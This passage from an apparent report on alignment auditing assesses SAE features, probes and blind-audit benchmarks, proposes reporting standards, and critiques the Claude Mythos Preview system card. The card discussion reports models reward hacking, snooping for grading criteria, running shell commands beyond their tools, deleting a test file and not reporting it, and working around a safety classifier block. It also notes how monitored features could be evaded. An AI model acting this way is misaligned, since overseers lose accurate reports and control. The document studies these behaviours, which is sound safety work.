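Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually stay close to the right theme, and that claims repeated over several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that let NLAs use several layers and positions, make them more effective on long transcripts, and reduce the number of false claims. They also found that long training can lower scores on some auditing tasks.

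### Many models, many tools

AuditBench uses 56 target models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hardcoding answers to test cases. They trained each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession, and on about 2% after the stronger of the two methods.

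The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. It could chat with the model in every audit. At the end of each one it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to chat | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
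| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Results from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| SAE features | Little benefit for any type of model |

On this evidence, reading a model's outputs works better than reading its features, provided that someone generates enough varied outputs. Steering models toward honesty misled the agent because the steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment.

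SAEs did help in one case that the paper highlights, a model that argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. A gap this large in the SAE's favor would arise by chance less than once in 100 comparisons, but the benchmark allows 56 such comparisons for each tool. The researchers had also tuned their SAE tool's filters on 12 models, including this one. Two of the output-based tools found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits.

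Another model hardcoded answers to test cases. The SAE tool returned relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent didn't use them and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces good evidence without improving the verdict. A more capable investigator might have connected the features to the hardcoding.

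The SAE tool was also quite limited. It returned the strongest features from one layer on 50 fixed prompts, so the agent could not apply the SAE to its own conversations. A behavior that appears only in discussions of legislation may barely affect the features active on those prompts. The output-based tools let the agent give hints and request up to 100 new examples at a time. Without the helper model that provided this support, the same three techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than chat. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a list of features, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

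The benchmark's scoring is generous in one respect, since it doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. The set includes no clean models, so the benchmark can't be used to measure which tools lead to false accusations.

A developer who cites a deception feature in a safety report is using an audit tool to support a definite conclusion, and readers need to know how often that tool is wrong. Some researchers object to ranking audit tools by score at all. In a comment on Marks (2025), *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Richard Ngo argued that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. That may well be true of progress in the long run, but a safety report relies on tools that already exist.

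### Features against probes

If researchers already know which behavior they are looking for and have labeled examples, the obvious alternative to a feature is a probe trained on the original activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods that used the activations directly.

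A team that tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test result will overstate what SAEs can do. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined two practitioners who had the same methods, except that one could also choose SAE classifiers. Each picked the method that did best on validation data and was scored on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, access to SAEs made scores slightly worse on average. It didn't meaningfully help when examples were scarce or when one group was much larger than the other. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did no better than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

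One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A deception feature that works on English chat could fail in the same way on code comments.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. The percentages are the share of datasets on which the SAE classifier won:

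| SAE classifier reads | Competing probes read | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Strongest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

The SAE classifier's share of wins rose almost ninefold when it could use the whole text, but it lost more than half of those wins when the probes could use the whole text too.

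SAEs did have one success, on a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. About a quarter of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabeled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had presumably learned some of the errors. This could matter for research on deception, where labels are often doubtful. But this is only one example, and the probe could also help researchers notice the bad labels.

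Direct methods also have an advantage in steering. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reports a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's output, in which directions computed from activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap.

For the coding assistant, a fair comparison would give the probe and the "deception" feature the same labeled reports, layer and number of tuning attempts. If the probe then catches more omitted failures at the same false-alarm rate, the feature adds nothing as a detector. The feature may still be easier to explain to a reader, but only if its label is right.

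Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) shows that a useful probe may need only simple examples and a simple calculation. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The interpretability company Goodfire took the average activation on simple synthetic code examples with hacking, subtracted the average on examples without it, and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probes generalized well beyond those examples and caught hacks that a language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning.

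The word "know" in the title is a stronger claim. To check what the direction meant, Goodfire looked at the internet texts that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in images. Researchers label SAE features using the same kind of evidence, which is biased toward the clearest cases. The detection results support a claim about conduct, which is what a monitor needs, but they don't show that the models have cheating as a goal.

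Goodfire's task also had many positive cases. Three leading open models hacked in 50–96% of their attempts at common agent benchmarks, so even a detector with many false alarms would have been right most of the time. Hidden goals in released models are presumably much rarer. *Breaking Bad* (2026) also notes that such probes are trained on the hacking itself, so someone has to know what hacking looks like first.

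### When nobody has labeled examples

The best defense of SAEs rests on that last requirement. Peng and colleagues, who recommend SAEs for discovery, point out that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers already know the concept. Researchers can't train a probe for a goal they haven't thought of, but an SAE provides millions of features before the investigation starts.

The argument is sound, so the study of 113 tasks can't settle whether features reveal goals. But a blind audit is a discovery task, and SAEs should do best there because the investigators don't know the goal. In the two automated comparisons, SAEs helped little or not at all unless their training data included documents about the goal.

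Two other discovery methods, the NLA and the generation of many varied outputs, also work without labeled examples, and both did better than SAEs in these audits. But an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to run on all tokens of a long transcript, while an SAE takes little enough compute to run at much larger scale. An SAE's output is also a simple calculation on the activation, which leaves less room for fabrication.

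One sensible approach is to use features to suggest a hypothesis and then test it by other means. If a feature for user complaints is unexpectedly active when the coding assistant omits a failed test, researchers can write tasks in which complaints are more or less likely, collect labeled reports and train a probe. This produces evidence that doesn't depend on the feature or its label.

### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

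All of these audits rely on the assumption that a method that finds planted goals would also find goals that arise in ordinary training, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

Audit success depends heavily on how a behavior was planted. AuditBench planted the same behaviors in two groups of models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger method. On the conversation-trained models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since results differ this much between two artificial methods, further evidence is needed before assuming that they carry over to natural goals.

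Planted goals may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a goal that develops over a long training run could be spread more widely across them. The hidden-objective model had also learned about its biases from documents that described them as a known, named phenomenon. A model that learned to avoid correction because correction led to lower rewards would have no such description to learn from, and an SAE might have no single feature for that goal.

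They could also be too hard. Long training might make a natural goal prominent in the activations, and the goal would appear in the data a developer uses to train its SAE. A model with a natural goal might also not have been specifically trained to conceal it. It is unknown which of these effects is larger.

Many of the planted behaviors are not goals. An assistant that becomes more and more peppy during a conversation has a habit, and AuditBench's models are also playing a character. Success on such models supports using a method for claims about conduct. To support claims about goals, organizers would need more models like the one with the hidden objective, where a single goal explains behavior in situations that look unrelated.

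Organizers could audit models whose misbehavior nobody planted. Open models often cheat on benchmarks, so organizers could choose one that started cheating during ordinary training and use a checkpoint from before the cheating as the clean copy. They would know what the model does but not why, so they could grade only part of the answer.

Sometimes training data can confirm a lead from NLA explanations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations of one such conversation, which suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The cause of a suspected goal will seldom be so easy to check.

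## What to publish, including null results

A developer can run every test described so far and still mislead readers by publishing only the striking results. Suppose a system card includes three transcripts in which a coding assistant hides a failed test while a "concealment" feature fires. If the researchers read ten random transcripts and found these three, the assistant probably hides failures in between 7% and 65% of transcripts. If they read 100,000 and found only these three, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

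How the researchers chose those transcripts also matters. With the 1% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the feature would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 honest transcripts. If one in 300 of the flagged transcripts looks incriminating by chance, a team that reads all 1,000 will find about three.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) makes the general point that when developers publish only positive results, an auditor or regulator can't tell whether there were no failures or they just weren't reported. It recommends requiring developers to report negative results along with the populations they came from.

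### The counts

For the coding assistant, the published counts might look like this:

| What to count | Example |
|---|---|
| Concepts | 10 searched for, of which 3 had no matching feature |
| Features | 240 inspected and 20 kept. The team rejected 130 for inaccurate labels, 50 as near-duplicates and 40 for tracking a topic |
| Transcripts flagged | 1,059 of 100,000, of which the team read 300 at random |
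| Transcripts discarded | 283 of the 300. In 150 the assistant was helping with a subject such as fraud, in 90 it disclosed the failure later, and in 43 the test log was unclear |
| Steering runs | 100 (20 features at 5 strengths). 12 changed the behavior as predicted, 71 had no clear effect and 17 garbled the output |
| Departures from the plan | 2: a higher threshold and a replacement dataset |

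The assistant hid a failure in 17 of the 300 flagged transcripts, or 5.7%, so any three that the developer prints are a selection from 17. The reasons for discarding the others matter too, because the figure would be 20% if the assistant had also hidden a failure in all 43 unclear cases. About 5 of the 100 steering runs would succeed by chance at the 5% level, so the 12 successes are weaker evidence than they seem.

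Researchers don't need to publish everything they tried. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, separates harmless omissions from biased ones with the example of a woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test. She can keep the drug result to herself without misleading anyone about the pregnancy. But if she takes 100 pregnancy tests and reports only the one positive result, she misleads people.

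By this standard, a team that makes a narrow claim about failed tests can leave out its search for humor features. A claim that the model has hidden goals is much broader. If the team would have reported finding a hidden goal after seeing signs of resentment, ambition or self-preservation, its unsuccessful searches for all three belong in the report.

Rubin doubts that preregistration adds much when researchers publish their data, materials and code and show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable analyses. Readers can then run the omitted tests themselves. This argument is a good one when the research is on open models, but readers still depend on the developer's plan and counts when the model is closed.

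### When finding nothing is informative

Rubin also argues that reporting more null results does little to balance the positive ones, because failing to find evidence of an effect isn't evidence that there is none. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher to support the view that researchers may safely ignore null results. But he grants that null results can make combined estimates more precise, save others from repeating an uninformative test, and suggest conditions that change an effect.

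Rubin is right about tests that had little chance of finding anything. Suppose the assistant omits 30% of failures, and turning off a feature would reduce this to 20%. With 50 reports per condition, researchers would have only about a 21% chance of getting a significant result, even though turning off the feature removes a third of the omissions. The probability of detecting an effect of a given size is called the test's power. Reaching 80% power would take about 290 reports per condition.

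In a large enough study, an equivalence test can provide evidence that any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as a difference of 5 percentage points. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. If it does, they can reject effects of 5 points or more in either direction at the 5% level.

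| Reports per condition | Omissions, feature unchanged | Omissions, feature off | 90% interval for the drop | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 28% | −13 to 17 points | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 30% | 29% | −1.4 to 3.4 points | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |

An ordinary significance test would give a null result in both rows, but only the first row fits Rubin's description. The result in the second row still applies only to the edit the researchers made, since the model may have another way to produce the behavior.

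A large sample doesn't help if the test can't show a difference. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on troubleshooting in virology labs, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's developer, SecureBio, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

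The best protection against misreading a null result is to test the method on cases where the answer is known to be positive. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, sets the rule that if this check fails, a null result supports a conclusion only about the method's sensitivity, not about the model. The paper also separates refusals from null results. In one experiment, models declined to name a layer in 967 of 1,184 trials, which is different from naming the wrong one.

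For the coding assistant, the known positives would be transcripts in which it hid a failure recorded in the test log. If the "concealment" feature does not activate on these transcripts, the researchers should report that they could not test for concealment.

If the feature passes, researchers can calculate what its silence rules out. Suppose it doesn't fire on any of 300 independent transcripts. The 95% upper limit on its firing rate is the rate $p$ at which 300 misses in a row would have a 5% chance:

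$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. But this limit applies to how often the feature fires. To get a limit on how often the assistant conceals something, researchers have to divide by the feature's recall:

| Recall | Upper limit on concealment after 0 hits in 300 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
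| 20% | 5.0% |
| 0% | None |

Recall is also an estimate. If the 60% comes from 12 hits on 20 known cases, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 36%, which would raise the limit to about 2.8%. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent. If the 300 transcripts are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the assistant behaves the same way on every attempt at a task, there are only 30 independent cases and the limit on the firing rate is 9.5%.

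If a developer reports zero hits, the feature may not be working in the setting tested. For example, a feature that fires on 1% of honest transcripts should produce about three false alarms in 300, and has only about a 5% chance of producing none.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an unusually full account of a disappointing result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

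They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources as the unfamiliar data. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals, and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only for a word count of the text. The unfamiliar data had different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

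| Classifier | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the ordinary probe | 0.048 below the ordinary probe |

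The prediction failed where the team had expected SAEs to do well. The last row suggests this was partly because the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

Smith and colleagues also reported which variations made no clear difference, including training the chat SAE from scratch and adding the probe's own data to the SAE's training. They listed several explanations that their data couldn't distinguish between. For instance, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAE might have failed to learn those concepts.

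They also reported one success. One of the best features for telling the two kinds of prompts apart seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless set contained questions, a flaw readers could not have discovered from the scores. They fixed the dataset and noted that the flaw had probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison slightly understated the value of SAEs.

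The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research, citing its own and other groups' negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues, who had compared SAEs and probes at the same time, similarly reported in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

In the discussion under DeepMind's post, Marks disputed what the experiment had shown. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better. In his view, the experiment tested whether it helps to base a classifier on a few sensible concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known flaws, not this experiment alone. The post described the design in enough detail to make this debate possible.

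In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now preferred work it could test on current models over attempts to understand them completely. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and design new ones only if those fail. The team didn't abandon SAEs, however. Later that month, Google DeepMind announced the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which McDougall and colleagues described as a response to a surge of research using SAEs to study how models work. The null result changed what the team expected from SAEs but didn't rule out the exploratory uses that Peng and colleagues recommend.

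### STREAM and its levels of credit

DeepMind's researchers chose to disclose all this. With a reporting standard, readers know what to expect in a report even when the results are awkward. Such a standard already exists for another part of system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

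STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which range from the threat a test addresses to the interpretation of its results. On each criterion, a report earns 1 point for full credit, 0.5 for meeting the minimum and 0 otherwise. To meet the minimum for statistical uncertainty, for example, a developer must give a confidence interval or a similar measure. Full credit also requires the number of test runs, with the figures in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion that applies.

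STREAM gives credit only for information in the system card itself, so details of a published benchmark that appear only in its original paper don't count. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the problem.

The most useful criterion for goal claims is falsification, which at minimum requires the developer to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the example answer, a fictional developer tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, such as the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

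Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, and counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. For each of 16 criteria, at least one report met it at least partially. No report met the other seven, which include falsification. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so other reports of the time would probably have done worse.

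### A one-page form for goal claims

The same two levels work for claims about a model's goals:

| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that names the model version and the kind of claim (representation, conduct, effect or goal) | Also the layer, dictionary, situation and comparison |
| Concept list | The list, and whether it predates the search | A time-stamped copy with an outside body, and all departures from the plan |
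| Search counts | Features inspected, transcripts searched, transcripts flagged | Also everything rejected or discarded, with reasons |
| Label | Precision on a random sample, with its size | Also recall on known cases, with intervals for both |
| Coverage | Variance explained, and listed concepts with no feature | Also training text, dead features and loss of performance |
| Baselines | Results for random features | Also simpler methods and control models |
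| Causal tests | Effects of turning the feature up and down | Also every strength tried, side effects and random directions |
| Blind audit | Result, or "not done" | Also attempts, tools and accusations against clean models |
| Null results | Searches and tests that found nothing | For each, the known-positive check and the smallest effect it could detect |
| Falsification | What result would have changed the conclusion | Proof that the developer registered this in advance |
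| Disagreements | Whether anyone disputed the interpretation | The competing views and how the team dealt with them |
| Withheld details | What is missing and why | A statement from a third party that has seen it |

The falsification item is stricter than STREAM's, which lets a developer earn full credit by admitting that it registered nothing. For the claim that the coding assistant hides failures to avoid correction, the entry might read, "We would have rejected this claim if the assistant hid failures equally often when nobody could act on its report."

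STREAM and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, both support the item on disagreements. *Evaluation Cards* also recommends including the evidence behind each competing view. In the earlier example of the model searching for credentials, if one researcher sees a motive in the "unsafe and risky code" feature and another sees a representation of danger, the report should include both interpretations.

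The form begins with the exact claim because papers tend to claim more than their methods justify. Joshi and colleagues had several language models compare what interpretability papers claimed with what their methods could support. Four of these models rated 34% to 51% of up to 186 claims as overstated. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain.

The developer should publish the score for each item rather than a total. A report with full credit on everything except null results would total 11 out of 12, even though its other numbers might all come from the searches that happened to succeed.

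### Cost, trade secrets and misuse

Developers often write system cards under time pressure, and a new form adds work. McCaslin and colleagues kept their template to three pages to limit this work, and many of their sample answers took only a few sentences. Most of the counts in the form take little effort if the team logs its searches and steering runs automatically from the start, but they are much harder to reconstruct afterward.

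Some of the research behind the form is expensive, especially a blind audit with dozens of specially trained models. A developer that can't afford one can write "not done" and make a smaller claim. Informal publication is enough for results that don't justify a paper, such as those collected in DeepMind's post. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could post negative results and replications for discussion.

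Disclosure can also put an honest developer at a disadvantage. A company that reports 71 steering runs without a clear effect may look less competent than a rival that reports only its three successes. A standard reporting form reduces this problem because readers would see that the rival left the line for failed runs blank.

A company can reasonably withhold some details to protect trade secrets. For example, the size of a dictionary or the text used to train it may reveal something about how the company builds its models. Precision, recall and the number of discarded transcripts reveal very little, so trade secrecy is not a good reason to omit them.

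The risk of misuse applies mainly to examples. People could learn how to evade oversight from transcripts in which a model does it, and anyone who knows which features a monitor watches could look for prompts that don't activate them. If the model's weights are open, they could also subtract those features' directions. STREAM addresses the same problem by allowing redaction. Its sample test question hides the pathogen and the genetic changes but shows the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing parts and the question's difficulty. A developer could similarly redact the commands in a transcript and keep the feature strengths, the test log and the assistant's final report.

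When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent party that has received them, such as a government AI security institute. The same arrangement would suit claims about a model's goals. The developer would give the independent party its logs, feature directions and full transcripts, and that party would state publicly what it had checked.

The developer usually chooses the outside body and controls its access, and readers learn almost nothing from a statement that someone "reviewed" the evidence. Such a statement would be more convincing if the outside body drew its own sample. If it picked 50 of the 283 discarded transcripts at random and agreed with the developer's reason for discarding each one, readers could be fairly confident that no more than about 6% of the discards were mistakes.

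## Applying the requirements to the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, when it gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it generally. Section 4.5, about 30 pages long, covers what Anthropic learned from the model's internals and was the source of the "strategic manipulation" headlines. It includes both careful experiments and loose readings of labels, so it is a good test of the reporting form. The scores below apply only to this section, since other parts of the card deal with behavior.

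### The monitoring pipeline

Anthropic used SAE features to look for trouble during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The pipeline had these steps:

1. The team listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behavior, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
2. An automated process built pairs of contrasting texts for the concepts, which the team used to find matching features.
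3. The team added notable features that it had come across while studying individual transcripts.
4. It periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
5. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a reference collection of transcripts.
6. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction.
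7. The team filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behavior and read the worst ones.

Much of this is good practice. The list came before the search, and the sixth step removes the most common false alarms. Anthropic also never used feature activations as a training signal. A model trained to suppress a deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it.

The 99th percentile is a relative threshold, however. Each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, even if none of them contains misconduct. If the pipeline monitored 50 features that fired independently, it would flag about 40% of such transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). If the sampled transcripts were longer than those in the calibration set, the features would flag more of them.

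The last step creates a different problem, because a feature unrelated to misconduct will still flag some transcripts that contain it, and reviewers who read only the worst cases will find those. They could test whether the feature is related to misconduct by comparing the rates of misconduct in flagged and unflagged transcripts. Anthropic offers its examples partly as evidence that this kind of monitoring is useful, but section 4.5 gives neither rate.

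In the best-known example, the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the search. The transcript shows that the model snooped, but it had not manipulated anyone. In another example, the model was working in a web browser and decided that its tools were inadequate, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active, and these labels fit what the model did.

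### The emptied files

One flagged task required a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training setup left the model without a deletion tool. It overwrote the files with empty content instead, which produced a valid solution. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while the model was considering this workaround.

In Anthropic's view, the model in such an episode was ignoring an implied restriction and represented this as morally wrong. Anthropic worried that rewarding this behavior in training could teach the model to disregard other restrictions, as in emergent misalignment.

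Apart from the feature, the evidence shows only that the model lacked a tool and found a reasonable substitute. The task required getting rid of the files, so it's hard to see whom the model wronged. The moral interpretation comes entirely from the feature's label, but a feature whose strongest examples concern guilt might also respond to failure, to workarounds in general, or to the apologetic tone that often goes with both.

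Researchers could distinguish between two of these explanations by running three versions of the task, all without the deletion tool:

| Instructions | If the feature tracks wrongdoing | If it tracks workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about emptying files | Perhaps some activation | Strong activation |
| Emptying files is forbidden, but the model does it anyway | Strong activation | Strong activation |
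| Emptying files is fine | Little or none | Strong activation |

The third version is the most informative, because the model would take the same action with permission. The bug is worth fixing whatever the result, so the feature was useful as a warning even if its label is wrong.

### The leaked answer

After the accidental database query returned the forbidden answer, the model wrote down much of its reasoning about how to use that answer. For example, its reasoning called for a confidence interval that looked "tight but not implausibly tight".

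| Moment | What the transcript shows | Active features | What the features add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer appears | The model remarks that it now has the data | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" | Evidence that these features can fire in this setting |
| The model explains itself | It reasons that its actions were unintentional | Rationalizing theft, "just following orders" | A hint that it regarded this as an excuse |
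| The model chooses an interval | It plans to avoid looking suspicious | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | Very little |

The features in the last row sound the most damning but add the least evidence, because the model had already stated its plan in plain English. Those words alone might activate a feature for avoiding suspicion. A team could still use the episode as a known case of concealment when estimating the feature's recall.

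The middle row depends much more on the features. Anthropic suggests that the model considered its own explanation somewhat disingenuous. But Anthropic also concluded that the query really was an accident, because the features did not activate during it. If so, the model was telling the truth about the query. Both interpretations can be right if the model was excusing its later use of the answer, but the labels don't identify which act it was excusing. A feature that responds to people's excuses may fire on "I didn't mean to" whether or not it is true. A simple check would be to measure the feature on transcripts in which an assistant sees something by accident, says so and reports it to the user.

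Anthropic interpreted similar features more cautiously in another episode. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the flag out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text did not mention any of these. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, and did not show that the model thought the circumvention was wrong. (The classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.)

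The same caution would suit the guilt feature. In the permissions case, Anthropic's activation verbalizer, a text-generating tool like the one in an NLA, described the model as considering the request legitimate. Anthropic acknowledges that such descriptions can be false, so they can't settle the question either.

### The deleted test and the missing grader feature

One episode closely resembles the example of the coding assistant that hides a failed test. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test. The model deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five target tests passed but did not mention the deletion.

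The activation verbalizer produced phrases about graders and penalties on roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. An SAE feature for self-aware rule breaking fired during the deletion, but Anthropic reported no SAE evidence of grader awareness. It suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature.

Disclosures like this are rare and valuable. This one also undermines the inference about the database query. Anthropic took the inactivity of its features as a sign that the model had no bad intent in that case, but as a sign that the SAE was inadequate in this one. Both interpretations may be correct, but without figures for recall, readers can't tell when a feature's inactivity is reliable evidence.

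The verbalizer's output also needs to be compared with its output from runs in which the model left the test file alone. According to the system prompt, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so it would not be surprising if the model thought of a grader in any run. If the output mentions graders just as often when the model leaves the file alone, it doesn't help explain the deletion. Anthropic says it did not test whether the supposed awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

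Anthropic compared how often the model showed evaluation awareness in tests and in ordinary use. In its automated behavioral audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being in a test, mostly unverbalized. In transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, the verbalizer found signs of awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, though Anthropic cautions that false positives might be more common in real high-stakes conversations. It also disclosed that a probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

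### What kind of claim each statement makes

Section 4.5 moves between representation, conduct, effect and goal claims, sometimes within a paragraph. These are its main statements in paraphrase:

| Statement | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A "strategic manipulation" feature activates while the model looks for grading criteria | Representation | A selected transcript, with the feature's strongest examples |
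| Active features often indicate some awareness that an action is unsafe or breaks rules | Conduct | Several selected transcripts |
| The "unsafe and risky code" feature can promote or inhibit misconduct | Effect | Steering in both directions, with data for one transcript |
| Positive-emotion vectors make destructive actions more likely | Effect | Steering across several scenarios, and matching differences without steering |
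| The model's desire to achieve the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk | Goal | Labels of features active during the search for credentials |

The evidence is strongest for the emotion vectors, which are not SAE features, and weakest for the goal claim, which Anthropic introduces with "We speculate". During the search for credentials, a "persist after failure" feature fired after each error. Features for fallback methods and changes of approach fired alongside it, and one that responds to words like "jackpot" grew stronger as the model made progress. These features all match what was happening as the model failed, tried something else and got closer. They would probably also fire while a model kept trying to fix a harmless bug.

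Researchers could test the speculation without using any features. If the wish to finish the user's task drives the search, the search should become less common when the user says the signed code change is optional. Anthropic ran this type of experiment on a different model later in the year.

The goal here is also the user's own. Section 4.5 doesn't claim that the model was pursuing a secret aim across conversations, but summaries can easily give that impression. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the policy institute IST, says that in one training episode the model "reasoned internally" about how to hide its actions from a grader. In the episode that best fits this description, the model had to complete a task without macros, but it used them anyway and defined an unused variable stating that it had not. The false statement is visible in the code,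 while the internal reasoning consists of phrases generated by the verbalizer, such as one about a trick to obscure intent. IST does include Anthropic's caveat that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

### Comparisons with the base model

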